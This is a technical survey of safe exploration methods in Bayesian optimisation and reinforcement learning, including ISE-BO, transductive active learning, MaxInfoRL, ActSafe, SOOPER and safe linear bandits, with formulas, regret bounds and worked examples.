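Hernández-Lobato and colleagues acknowledge that the exact gain is not additive, as the example with D shows. Their score is additive only because they assume that the readings are independent once the location of the optimum is known. In that example, the assumption would give a joint reading a score of 0.43 nats instead of 0.56. Despite this error, the assumption is useful because it gives the learner a separate score for each function, so the learner can choose the function and option with the highest score. If the functions take different amounts of time to measure, the learner can divide each score by the expected measurement time.

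The approximation seems to do little harm in practice. Hernández-Lobato, Gelbart and colleagues (2015), in *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, compared it with a slow calculation based on random sampling. The two performed almost equally well on 500 random one-dimensional problems. However, both methods treated the functions as independent once the optimum was known, so the comparison tests only the other approximations.

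They also tuned 12 settings of a neural network that had to make its predictions within 2 milliseconds. Their baseline was constrained expected improvement, which multiplies the expected improvement over the best option so far by the probability of satisfying the constraints. After 50 trials, PESC's recommended networks had an average error of 7 per cent, against 49 per cent for the baseline. A network that broke the time limit counted as 100 per cent wrong, and each method had only five runs, so the gap is less dramatic than it looks. In a very noisy experiment on tuning a sampling algorithm, PESC was slightly ahead.

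PESC cannot replace ISE-BO when the trials involve a patient or a drone, because it lets the learner try any option, including probably unsafe ones. Only the final recommendation has to satisfy the constraints with high probability. Still, PESC's target corrects a weakness of ISE, which rewards learning about an option's safety even when that option could not be the best.

Constrained MES, from Perrone and colleagues, has a similar purpose but uses the value of the constrained optimum instead of its location. It does not add separate scores. If the optimum is worth $f^*$, then no option can both satisfy the constraint and beat $f^*$. Let $Z_c$ be the model's probability that an option satisfies the constraint and $Z_y$ the probability that it beats $f^*$. The chance that it does not do both is

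$$Z = 1 - Z_c Z_y,$$

and the product ties the objective to the constraint in the score. The method also works when the learner sees only whether a trial met the constraint. This happens when a training run crashes for lack of memory and leaves no record of how much it needed. Crashes waste resources, but Perrone and colleagues allow them as part of the search.

### ISE-BO in tests

Bottero and colleagues first tested ISE-BO on 50 functions drawn from a two-dimensional GP, with 100 trials per run. They compared it with SafeOpt, MES confined to the safe set, and unrestricted MES, and scored each method by simple regret.

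When one function served as both objective and constraint, ISE-BO, SafeOpt and confined MES performed about equally. The edge of the safe set often looked promising for the objective too, so confined MES expanded the set as a side effect of searching for the optimum. When the objective and constraint were independent draws, confined MES did very badly, while ISE-BO and SafeOpt again performed about equally. The results confirm that a learner needs some incentive to expand the safe set, but they don't show that information is a better incentive than interval width.

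The average violation rate was 0.001 for ISE-BO and SafeOpt, 0.004 for confined MES and 0.379 for unrestricted MES. Bottero and colleagues label these figures percentages, but they are more likely fractions, which would mean unrestricted MES broke the constraint in 38 per cent of its trials. The first three methods should have similar rates because they all use the same test to decide which options are safe.

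ISE-BO did better than SafeOpt in two settings chosen to expose the limitations of interval widths. In one, the safe seed lay between a modest local optimum and a better region. The learner could reach the better region only through a narrow stretch where the function came very close to the safety limit. ISE-BO explored the local optimum first, then measured the narrow stretch precisely enough to get past it. SafeOpt took longer whenever its Lipschitz constant was too low or too high.

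In the other setting, the function had two equally good optima on opposite sides of the seed, and readings were noisier on one side. Bottero and colleagues ran this test 30 times in four dimensions and 30 times in six. In each round they searched for the next trial only along a randomly chosen line, since optimising the ISE score over $x$ and $z$ together doubles the number of dimensions. ISE-BO reached better options in fewer trials than methods based on SafeOpt and StageOpt. Those methods divided their trials about evenly between the two sides, so many of their trials were on the noisy side, where they gained little.

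They also ran two simulated control tasks. In the first, ISE without MES tuned two gains of a controller that balances a pendulum, with the pendulum's swing limited to 0.5 radians per second. ISE explored along the edge of the safe set until it had certified the entire safe region. In the second, ISE-BO tuned two gains for a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, to keep it upright with as little movement and effort as possible. Over 30 runs, ISE-BO performed about as well as SafeOpt, and both found good settings faster than confined MES.

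The evidence for ISE-BO's greater efficiency therefore comes from problems with uneven noise or a badly chosen Lipschitz constant. On ordinary problems it roughly matches SafeOpt, but the user does not have to choose a Lipschitz constant. None of the tests compared the maximum with the sum.

### Asking only about options that could be best

ISE-BO still has the fault that Turchetta and colleagues found in StageOpt. Because the ISE score ignores $f$, the learner may use trials to certify the safety of an option that cannot be the best.

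*Transductive Active Learning* avoids this by separating the options that the learner may measure from those it wants to know about. Its rule, ITL (information-based transductive learning), picks the permitted trial that reveals most about the function values at a set $\mathcal{A}$ of targets:

$$x_n = \arg\max_{x \in S_n}\ I\big(f_{\mathcal{A}};\, y_x\big).$$

The notation is for a single unknown function, and $f_{\mathcal{A}}$ stands for its values at all the targets together. For safe optimisation, the targets are the options that might be safe and might also be the best:

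$$\mathcal{A}_n = \{x : u_n^s(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ u_n^f(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_n} l_n^f(x')\}.$$

These targets are SafeOpt's maximisers, extended to options the learner has not yet certified. In the original example the targets are A, B and D. The learner may still measure C to find out about D. If D's upper bound on $f$ falls to 0.7, below A's lower bound, D is no longer a target and the learner has no reason to measure C. GoOSE does much the same by choosing one target and then looking for expanders that lead to it. ITL scores each trial by what it reveals about all the targets together, so a trial that helps with several of them is credited for each, but information that two targets share is counted only once.

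One set of targets covers both kinds of exploration. A trial of a target inside the safe set mainly helps to find the optimum, and a trial that reveals something about a target outside it helps to expand the set. The learner therefore has no separate scores to combine by taking their maximum or sum. However, ITL measures how precisely the learner knows the values at the targets, not whether the targets are safe. It can therefore give a high score to a reading that makes the estimate of $s$ more precise at an option already known to be safe or unsafe.

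The theory separates the uncertainty that trials can remove from the uncertainty that they cannot. Under a condition on how the information from successive trials accumulates, the variance at a target $x$ after $n$ trials satisfies

$$\sigma_n^2(x) \le \eta_S^2(x) + C\,\frac{\gamma_{\mathcal{A},S}(n)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first term, $\eta_S^2(x)$, is the variance that would remain even with perfect knowledge of the function at every option in $S$. It is zero inside the safe set but usually positive outside. The second term shrinks with more trials if the kernel is smooth enough. Its numerator is the most information that $n$ trials in $S$ can reveal about the targets, so a smaller set of targets can speed up learning.

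In the example, suppose C is the only safe option correlated with D, with a correlation of 0.8. Perfect knowledge of $s$ at C would leave D with a variance of 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3. If $s$ at C is really 0.9, D's lower bound ends at $0.5 - 2 \times 0.3 = -0.1$, and no number of trials can certify D as safe. Certification would require a true value of at least 1.0 at C, which has a probability of about 40 per cent. The learner can calculate how much uncertainty about D it can hope to remove before it runs any trials.

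For safe optimisation, *Transductive Active Learning* proves that every trial is safe with high probability and that the learner eventually comes within any chosen error of the best reachable option. The result also covers continuous sets of options, which the theorem for ISE-BO does not, but it gives no simple figure for the number of trials required.

Its experiments compared ITL and VTL, a variant that minimises the total variance at the targets, with ISE and several versions of SafeOpt. On a one-dimensional problem and a simulated quadcopter, ITL and VTL did better than SafeOpt, which was more conservative and expanded in directions that could not contain the optimum. On a two-dimensional problem, they did better than ISE, which only expands. VTL did slightly better than ITL, probably because whether an option qualifies as safe depends on its own variance, not on the joint entropy of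 all the targets. The comparison used ISE without MES, so it shows the benefit of combining expansion with optimisation, but not whether ITL's single set of targets works better than ISE-BO's two scores.

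## Adding exploration bonuses to the reward in reinforcement learning

ISE-BO and ITL score a trial by the information it provides, regardless of its reward. This is acceptable when only the final answer matters, but a robot that has to do useful work while it learns needs a rule that also counts the reward it collects. A common approach in reinforcement learning is to add an exploration bonus to the reward and choose the option with the highest sum. This combines exploitation, task exploration and safety exploration in a single score, and the weight of the bonus sets the balance between them.

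### Policies, costs and a learned model

A trial in reinforcement learning is an episode made up of many steps. At each step the learner observes a state $x$, such as a car's position and speed, and takes an action $a$, such as a steering angle. It then earns a reward $r(x,a)$ and incurs a cost $c(x,a)$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The learner wants the policy with the highest expected total reward whose expected total cost stays within a limit $d$:

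$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(x_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(x_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later steps count for less. (From here on, $\Gamma$ stands for the maximum information gain, because $\gamma$ is the usual symbol for the discount factor.) In the notation used earlier, each policy is an option, $J_r$ is the objective $f$, and $d - J_c$ is the constraint $s$. The limit applies to the expected cost, so an unlucky episode can exceed it even under a safe policy. A limit of this kind suits harms that average out, such as wear, better than harms such as a fatal crash.

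The dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state, are unknown, so the learner fits a model of them. After $n$ episodes, the model predicts the next state with a mean $\mu_n(x,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(x,a)$. This uncertainty comes from limited data and does not include the randomness of the environment. For small problems, a Gaussian process (GP) provides both quantities. For larger ones, $\sigma_n$ is usually the disagreement among several neural networks trained on the same data.

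Nobody can list the safe policies when each policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters. But learning about the dynamics in some states improves the predictions for every policy that passes through those states, so methods in this field direct exploration to where $\sigma_n$ is large.

### MaxInfoRL: paying for information

Many popular algorithms explore by choosing actions randomly. In Boltzmann exploration, the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(Q(x,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q(x,a)$ is the total reward the learner expects after taking action $a$ in state $x$. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how random the choice is. Two actions with the same estimated value are equally likely, even if the learner has tried one a thousand times and the other never.

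Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MAXINFORL*, add the information gain about the dynamics and rewards to the exponent. An action that promises one more nat of information becomes about 2.7 times as likely. In practice their policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\,Q(x,a) - \alpha_1 \ln \pi(a\mid x) + \alpha_2\, I(x,a)\,\big], \qquad I(x,a) = \sum_j \ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{\sigma_{n,j}(x,a)^2}{\sigma_\nu^2}\Big).$$

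The middle term rewards randomness, as in the standard method. The last term is the bonus, which is an upper bound on the information gain. It has one summand for each component of the next state and one for the reward. A component whose uncertainty equals the standard deviation of the noise contributes 0.69 nats, and one whose uncertainty is a tenth of that contributes 0.01 nats.

No single weight $\alpha_2$ suits every task, because rewards have different scales and the available information depends on the model. MaxInfoRL adjusts the weight during training, so the designer doesn't have to pick it. It compares the current policy with a lagging copy of that policy, raising the weight when the current policy's expected information gain is lower than the copy's and lowering it when the gain is higher. However, this only keeps the policy about as exploratory as it recently was, and doesn't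 measure how much exploration the task needs.

Sukhija and colleagues added the bonus to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm based on Boltzmann exploration. They compared this version of MaxInfoRL with plain SAC and four other ways of using a bonus, with five random seeds per task. Two of these four spent the first quarter of the run on exploration alone and the rest on reward. The other two added the bonus to the reward; one normalised the bonus, and the other tuned its weight by a different rule from MaxInfoRL's. MaxInfoRL did well on every task, while each baseline matched it on some tasks and failed on others.

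The differences were clearest when the researchers penalized large actions. Doing nothing then becomes a local optimum, where SAC often settled. The alternative tuning rule quickly reduced its exploration bonus to zero, so its learner also became greedy. MaxInfoRL performed best and learned to swing up a pendulum within 10,000 steps, but it has to train an ensemble of models only to calculate the bonus, which adds computing time.

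### ActSafe: explore first, collect reward later

MaxInfoRL has no cost limit, so nothing keeps it from exploring dangerous actions. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, confine exploration to safe policies and, like StageOpt, keep expansion and optimisation apart. For the first $n^*$ episodes their algorithm ignores the reward and runs the safe policy that it expects to pass through the most uncertain states and actions:

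$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \in S_n}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,g}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\sigma_{n-1}(x_t,a_t)\|\Big].$$

Here $T$ is the length of an episode and $g$ ranges over all dynamics that the data still allow, so the learner also assumes the dynamics that would let it see the most. In the idealised version, a policy joins the safe set $S_n$ if the worst-case cost of a certified policy, plus a measure of the difference between the two policies, does not exceed $d$. This is SafeOpt's Lipschitz test applied to policies. The practical version only requires the policy's own worst-case cost to be at most $d$.

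ActSafe learns the dynamics wherever safe policies can go. Because it has no list of expanders, this includes places that have no bearing on any uncertified policy. After $n^*$ episodes, it switches to maximising reward within the safe set.

The theorem has two parts, which hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every episode is safe. And once the first phase is over, the learner can compute a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one reachable from the safe seed in $H$ rounds of expansion. The required $n^*$ is the smallest whole number that satisfies

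$$\frac{n^*}{\Gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4} \ge \frac{(H+1)\,T^6\,K}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $K$ collects constants of the problem. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies $n^*$ by at least 64.

This is a bound on simple regret, because it concerns only the policy available at the end. During the first phase the learner picks policies for their uncertainty, and any of them could earn no reward. A user who knows the total number of episodes $N$ in advance can derive a crude bound on cumulative regret by assuming the largest possible loss in every early episode and a loss of $\varepsilon$ in every later one. Since $n^*$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ makes this bound grow roughly as $N^{2/3}$. Learners that keep weighing reward against uncertainty typically have bounds that grow as $\sqrt N$. For a million episodes, $N^{2/3}$ is 10,000, while $\sqrt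 N$ is 1,000.

With a GP model, ActSafe explored for ten episodes on a pendulum and on a pole hinged to a cart, and incurred no safety costs. A version that relied only on the model's mean predictions did incur costs, as did an exploration method with no safety constraint. Because of its caution, ActSafe ended with lower rewards than either. As and colleagues also tested an ensemble version on navigation tasks with only images as input. It exceeded the cost limit far less than earlier methods, but only after a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which the limit did not apply.

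One of their comparisons used a cart-pole task with rare rewards. ActSafe found useful policies, as did a learner that added model uncertainty to the reward as a bonus from the start. Learners that acted at random or pursued only the reward found none. ActSafe did better than the learner with the bonus, which is evidence for separate phases. But this is a single task, and the performance of a bonus depends on its weight.

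### SOOPER: a cautious policy on standby

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) return to a single phase in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a prior policy $\hat\pi$ that is safe but performs poorly. An engineer might train this policy in a simulator or on recorded data, penalizing it for entering situations that the simulator or data cover badly. The policy must stay within the cost limit under every version of the dynamics that seems possible before SOOPER starts learning.

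The prior policy replaces the safe seed, and it can also take over in the middle of an episode. At every step, SOOPER's learning policy $\pi_n$ proposes an action. The learner adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then lets the prior policy finish the episode:

$$\Phi_t = \sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(x_\tau,a_\tau) + \gamma^t\, Q_n(x_t,a_t).$$

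The estimate $Q_n$ comes from simulating the prior policy on the mean model, with a penalty of $\lambda_{\text{pess}}\|\sigma_n\|$ added to the cost of each step. If $\Phi_t$ is below $d$, the learner takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the learner follows the prior policy until the episode ends.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the episode has accumulated a cost of 6, with all costs discounted to the start of the episode. The model predicts a further cost of 2.5, and the uncertainty penalty is 2. The total of 10.5 exceeds the limit, so the prior policy takes over. In a later episode, the learner has a better model of the dynamics, so the penalty in the same situation is only 1. The total is now 9.5, and the learner may continue. SOOPER thus expands its safe set without ever listing safe policies, because its check interrupts fewer policies as $\sigma_n$ shrinks.

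Before each action, the learner checks that it could take the action, hand over control and still finish within the limit in expectation. If the next proposed action fails the check, the learner hands over control instead. This keeps the expected cost within the limit, by the previous check. If no proposal ever fails, the accumulated cost stays below the limit throughout. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Unlike GoSafeOpt, SOOPER can enforce a limit on a total, such as energy, because its check includes the cost already accumulated in the episode.

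The learner trains $\pi_n$ inside its model, where it may safely imagine breaking the limit. An imagined episode ends as soon as the check would call in the prior policy. It then pays a final reward, a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from that state onwards:

$$\tilde r(x_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} \underline{V}^{\hat\pi}_r(x_t) & \text{if } \Phi_t \ge d, \\ 0 & \text{once the episode has ended,}\\ r(x_t,a_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

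If the prior policy would earn 5 from some state, training favours a route that passes the check and earns 8, but it favours the handover if the best such route earns only 4. Because the constraint is built into the rules of the imagined world, any standard algorithm for unconstrained problems can find the policy. SAILR, an earlier method that also trains on episodes cut short by a backup policy, leaves the user to choose the size of the final reward.

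### One uncertainty, two purposes

With these rewards in place, SOOPER chooses its policy by

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\tilde r(x_t,a_t) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\|\sigma_n(x_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big],$$

with imagined episodes that follow the mean model. The same $\sigma_n$ appears twice because the theory contains only one unknown, the dynamics. An error in predicting the next state spoils the estimate of the reward to come and the estimate of the cost to come. A visit to an uncertain state therefore helps the learner to rank policies, and it also shrinks the penalty in the safety check. In the bandit problems of the earlier sections, $f$ and $s$ are separate unknown functions, and learning about one need not say anything about the other. When SOOPER also has to learn the reward and cost functions, as it does in the experiments,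 their uncertainties join the same bonus.

Wendl and colleagues derive the two weights from two sources of regret.

- The check may interrupt even the best policy while the model is poor. The resulting loss is at most $\eta_n$ times the uncertainty that the policy meets along the way, and $\lambda_{\text{expand}} = 3\eta_n$.
- The learner may misjudge which policy earns most in the imagined world. Here the factor is $\lambda_n$, and $\lambda_{\text{explore}} = 3\lambda_n$.

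The factor of 3 comes from two steps in the proof. Exchanging one comparison policy for another uses up one unit of each weight, and averaging two inequalities halves the remaining two. This leaves one unit, which is enough to cover the regret.

$\eta_n$ depends mostly on the safety margin of the best policy, $\delta_c$. This is the smallest gap, over all points in an episode, between the limit and the expected total cost of following the best policy up to that point and then handing over. The check interrupts the best policy only if the uncertainty, multiplied by a constant, exceeds this gap. Halving the gap doubles $\lambda_{\text{expand}}$, so the bonus must be much larger when the best policy runs close to the limit.

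The formulas for the weights give enormous values. Take a state with four components, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.99$, and rewards, costs and a kernel that never exceed 1. The penalty weight is

$$\lambda_{\text{pess}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt 4)\,\beta}{0.1} = 5{,}940.$$

An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would add 594 to the estimated cost of an episode, although an episode's cost cannot exceed 100. The exploration weight is about 36,000. The expansion weight contains the factor $(2+\lambda_{\text{pess}})^2\lambda_{\text{pess}}$, which alone is about 200 billion. With weights this large, the learner would almost ignore reward until its uncertainty had nearly vanished, much like ActSafe in its first phase.

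### What the regret bound assumes

SOOPER's main theorem is that cumulative regret over $N$ episodes grows no faster than $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ is the maximum information gain from about $N\log N$ observations. The bound includes regret from every episode, even those with heavy exploration, whereas ActSafe's theorem does not. For a squared exponential kernel, $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough that the average regret per episode tends to zero. For rougher kernels, $\Gamma$ can grow as a power of $N$, and the bound guarantees this only if the exponent is below $1/7$. Even with $\Gamma$ fixed at 5 and all other constants set to 1, the bound on average regret per episode would not fall below 1 until about 78,000 episodes.

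The proof requires the usual assumptions of smooth dynamics, with a known norm bound and Lipschitz constants, and Gaussian noise. It also requires three conditions specific to this method.

The best policy must stay strictly within the cost limit, since otherwise $\delta_c$ would be zero. The prior policy's expected future cost must also be no higher than the best policy's from every state. If this second condition fails, SOOPER still converges, but only to the best policy among those that always leave the prior policy able to finish within the limit. This corresponds to the reachable safe optimum, with the prior policy in place of the seed.

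The prior policy must also act with some randomness. After the check interrupts an episode, there is no data on what the learner's own policy would have done next. The proof relies on the prior policy occasionally taking similar actions by chance, and the bound includes a constant that grows as this becomes rarer. For a single action between −1 and 1, the main factor in this constant is about 3,000 if the prior policy's random variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, but it has 87 digits if the standard deviation is 0.1. A cautious policy would normally vary little, so the bound is not a useful estimate of how long SOOPER takes.

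### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid, a point robot that must avoid obstacles, and a race car. They trained each prior policy under altered physics, such as a different pole length or friction, and then let the learner continue under the true physics. The baselines were SAILR and two standard methods for constrained problems, CRPO and a primal-dual method, neither of which guarantees safety during learning. All of them started from the same prior policy, and each experiment used five seeds.

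On every task, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit and matched or beat every baseline that also did. The same was true when the prior policy came from two million recorded steps instead of a simulator. SOOPER also learned the cart-pole task safely from small greyscale images. The tests did not include ActSafe, so they don't show whether a single bonus works better than separate phases.

The researchers also removed or changed parts of the algorithm to see what each contributed. When imagined episodes no longer ended at a handover, the learner had no incentive to avoid handovers, and its costs stayed high in the cart-pole and race-car tasks. When the episodes did end there, it used the prior policy less and less. A good prior policy helped with both the task and safety. In a navigation task with a goal half the usual size, a learner that started from the prior policy but whose only emergency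 response was braking stayed safe but improved more slowly. Learners that started from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

They tested the bonus itself only on the cart-pole task. With a small weight, the learner explored too little and failed to expand the safe region, and with a large one it gave up too much reward. Cumulative regret was lowest at intermediate weights, and the choice of weight mattered less as the run grew longer. They changed both weights together, and because the objective contains only their sum, no experiment with it could separate their effects. The result confirms that the size of the bonus matters, but doesn't show how much of the bonus is needed to expand the safe region. It also shows that the weight in the practical algorithm is tuned rather than calculated.

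Finally, they trained a real remote-controlled car that receives 60 commands per second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and the cost of hitting one depended on the car's kinetic energy. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five seeds, the final reward was about twice that of the prior policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. They then trained a prior policy on 25,000 steps recorded from the real car, and SOOPER again improved on it safely. These trials show that the method works despite delays and noise that its theory leaves out. The trials had no baseline, so the improvement might come more from the prior policy and the safety check than from the bonus.

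### A weighted bonus on the four options

A bandit version of the bonus needs separate terms for $f$ and $s$. A natural score is the upper bound on $f$ plus a multiple of the uncertainty about $s$:

$$\mu^f(x) + 2\,\sigma^f(x) + \lambda\,\sigma^s(x).$$

| Option | Score | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 3$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.2 + 0.1\lambda$ | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| B | $1.5 + 0.2\lambda$ | **1.5** | **2.1** | 2.5 |
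| C | $0.6 + 0.4\lambda$ | 0.6 | 1.8 | **2.6** |

C initially scores higher than B only when $\lambda$ exceeds 4.5. With a smaller weight, the learner tries B first and may switch to C once it has learned more about B. Suppose again that readings match the estimates, the noise variance is 0.25, and a trial affects only the option tried. With $\lambda = 3$, the learner tries B four times and then C. With $\lambda$ at or below 1, it never tries C, because A's score is always at least 1.0 and C's never exceeds 1.0.

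A weight that is large enough to start safety exploration can be too small to finish it. If the correlation between $s$ at C and at D is 0.9, the learner needs 20 trials of C to certify D. But each trial shrinks C's bonus, and once C's score falls below 1.0, the learner permanently stops choosing C. This happens after at most seven trials with $\lambda = 3$ and at most 17 with $\lambda = 5$. The learner can complete all 20 only if $\lambda$ is above about 5.5. The weights in SOOPER's theorem avoid this problem because they grow with the number of episodes. In linear bandits, a larger bonus on the reward can itself lead the learner to expand the safe set, and the required size of the bonus can be derived theoretically.

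The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the units of $f$ and $s$, as does SafeOpt's comparison of widths. Moreover, $\sigma^s$ is only a proxy for the learner's goal of certifying new options. C would get the same score if it were uncorrelated with D and trying it could certify nothing. Suppose we add a certified option F that is uncorrelated with every other option. F has the same estimates for $f$ as C, and its estimate for $s$ has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is far from the safety limit. Reducing the uncertainty about F's $s$ would therefore be useless, yet F scores higher than C for any positive $\lambda$. ISE and ITL would both give F a score close to zero.

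SOOPER's bonus has the same weakness in principle. The proof uses total uncertainty along a route as an upper limit on the loss from unnecessary handovers, and that limit can be high even where the loss is zero. The mismatch is probably smaller than in the bandit example, because many policies share the same dynamics and what the learner finds out on one route often helps on others.

### When a bonus misleads the learner

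Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, raise two general objections to exploration bonuses, also called intrinsic rewards. First, a bonus changes the problem, since the learner now maximises something other than the original reward. Second, if the bonus persists, the final policy may differ from the best one for the original task. In MaxInfoRL's convergence theorem, for example, the optimum is for the reward and bonuses combined.

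They also object that some bonuses reward noise. A popular kind is proportional to the learner's error in predicting the next state. If an action's outcome is random with a standard deviation of 0.5, the prediction error stays at about 0.5 even when the learner knows the distribution exactly, so the learner keeps repeating the action. In contrast, the uncertainty of a GP with a prior variance of 1 about the average outcome falls to 0.05 after 100 readings, and the information bonus used by MaxInfoRL falls to 0.01.

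Caron and colleagues base their reply on this contrast. They prove that bonuses based on information gain shrink to zero once the learner is sufficiently certain about the dynamics and the rewards, so the altered problem becomes the original one again. In SOOPER, $\sigma_n$ also measures missing knowledge rather than noise, and SOOPER's regret bound includes any reward the learner gives up for the bonus. Both objections therefore have an answer in theory.

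The answer is weaker in practice because an ensemble's disagreement only estimates what the learner does not know. Networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction, and their predictions can differ for a long time when an outcome is merely noisy. Wendl and colleagues report that the estimates were reliable in their experiments. A real run also ends long before the bonus has vanished, and in the cart-pole test a large weight on the bonus lowered the reward collected over the run.

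A user can remove the bonus's distortion from the final policy by retraining it in the learned model without the bonus, but this does not recover the episodes spent exploring irrelevant states. In SOOPER, at least, a misleading bonus cannot make the learner unsafe, because the check that switches control to the prior policy does not depend on the bonus.

A bonus can also fade too soon for a safe learner. Many methods limit the distortion from the bonus by multiplying it by a factor that declines over time. If the factor declines before the learner has certified the region that contains the best policy, the learner becomes greedy inside a safe set that is too small. The rival tuning rule in the MaxInfoRL tests, which cut its own bonus to zero, would have this effect under a safety constraint. A schedule that suits task exploration can therefore be too short for expanding the safe set, which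 helps only after enough trials have certified something new.

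## Linear and monotone problems: a larger reward bonus in place of separate expansion

A user who adds a bonus for uncertainty about safety, as in the last version of the four-option example, has to guess its weight. In linear problems, where reward and cost are both proportional to the amounts of an action's ingredients, the user can get the weight from theory. The learner also doesn't need a separate bonus for safety, because it can enlarge the bonus it already adds to the reward.

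### Linear bandits with a cost limit

In a linear bandit, an action is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, such as the amounts of several drugs in a mixture. Its expected reward is $\theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ holds the unknown effect of one unit of each drug. In the safe version, the action also has an expected cost $\omega^\top x$, where $\omega$ is also unknown, and this cost must stay at or below a limit $\tau$ in every round. In the earlier notation, $f(x) = \theta^\top x$ and $s(x) = \tau - \omega^\top x$.

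Linearity lets the learner extrapolate from cautious trials. Suppose a full dose may be unsafe, so the learner gives a tenth of it 100 times. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average reading has a standard error of 0.01. Multiplying that average by ten gives an estimate for the full dose with a standard error of 0.1, although the learner has never tried that dose.

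In general, the learner estimates $\theta$ and $\omega$ by least squares, and with high probability the error at any action $x$ is at most

$$\beta\,\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \beta\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over past actions and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The width is small for actions that resemble many past ones. If every trial returns readings of both reward and cost, the same matrix $\Sigma$ applies to both estimates, so a trial that makes the reward estimate more precise does the same for the cost estimate. The enlarged bonus depends on this.

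### Safe-LUCB: random safe trials, then optimism

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, keep safety exploration in a separate phase. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, minimises a loss $\theta^\top x$ subject to $\theta^\top B x \le \tau$, where $B$ is a known matrix. The learner observes only the loss, so it has to infer $\theta^\top B x$ from its estimate of $\theta$.

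The learner knows that the length of $\theta$ is at most $S$, so any action with $\|Bx\| \le \tau/S$ is safe whatever $\theta$ is. For the first $T'$ rounds it draws actions at random from this small set. In each later round it finds the actions that are safe for every $\theta$ in its confidence region and optimistically picks the one with the lowest plausible loss.

Optimism normally guarantees that the chosen action looks at least as good as the best one, but the guarantee can fail here because the best action may not yet be certified as safe. Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the "regret of safety" and use the random phase to limit it.

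The required length of that phase depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the limit and the cost of the best safe action. If $\Delta$ is positive and the learner knows it, the best action can be certified with a random phase whose length is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, times a factor that grows logarithmically with the total number of rounds $T$. After that, Safe-LUCB behaves like an ordinary linear bandit algorithm, and its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. The phase can still be long. Consider a two-dimensional problem with a limit of 0.5, noise of 0.1, a million rounds and a failure probability of 0.05. With the remaining constants set to 1, the formula gives about 16,000 random trials if $\Delta = 0.1$ and about 64,000 if $\Delta = 0.05$.

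If $\Delta$ is zero, the best action lies on the limit, and the proof does not guarantee that any finite random phase will certify it. The certified set falls short of it by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T'}$. Ignoring constants, regret is $T'$ during the random phase and $T/\sqrt{T'}$ afterwards. The total is smallest when $T'$ is about $T^{2/3}$, which makes regret grow as $T^{2/3}$, the same rate as in the crude bound for ActSafe.

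The $\sqrt T$ rate covers only problems in which the limit does not change the best action. When the objective is linear and the action set is convex, a best safe action strictly within the limit would also be best without the limit. The more interesting problems therefore get the slower $T^{2/3}$ rate, and Amani and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could improve on that rate when $\Delta$ is zero.

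They also propose a variant for users who do not know $\Delta$. It computes a lower confidence bound on $\Delta$ during the random phase and ends the phase once it has run as long as that bound requires. In simulations with $\Delta > 0$, this variant had lower regret than Safe-LUCB run as if $\Delta = 0$. In another simulation, Safe-LUCB did much worse without its random phase.

### SEGE: mixing a baseline with a random action

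Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, spread safety exploration over the whole run. Their safety constraint is on the reward itself, whose expected value must be at least $b$ in every round. The learner knows a baseline action that earns at least $b_0 > b$. They call the difference $b_0 - b$ an exploration budget, which renews every round.

To explore, their algorithm SEGE (safe exploration and greedy exploitation) plays a mixture of a safe action and a random one:

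$$x_t = (1-\rho)\,x_{\text{safe}} + \rho\,u_t.$$

Suppose the rewards of any two actions differ by at most $D$, which the learner can compute from the size of the action set and the limit on $\theta$. Moving a fraction $\rho$ of the way from the safe action to any other then lowers the reward by at most $\rho D$, so the mixture is safe if $\rho \le (b_0-b)/D$. The safe action is the baseline at first. Once the highest lower confidence bound of any action reaches $b_0$, the learner uses the action with that bound as the safe action instead.

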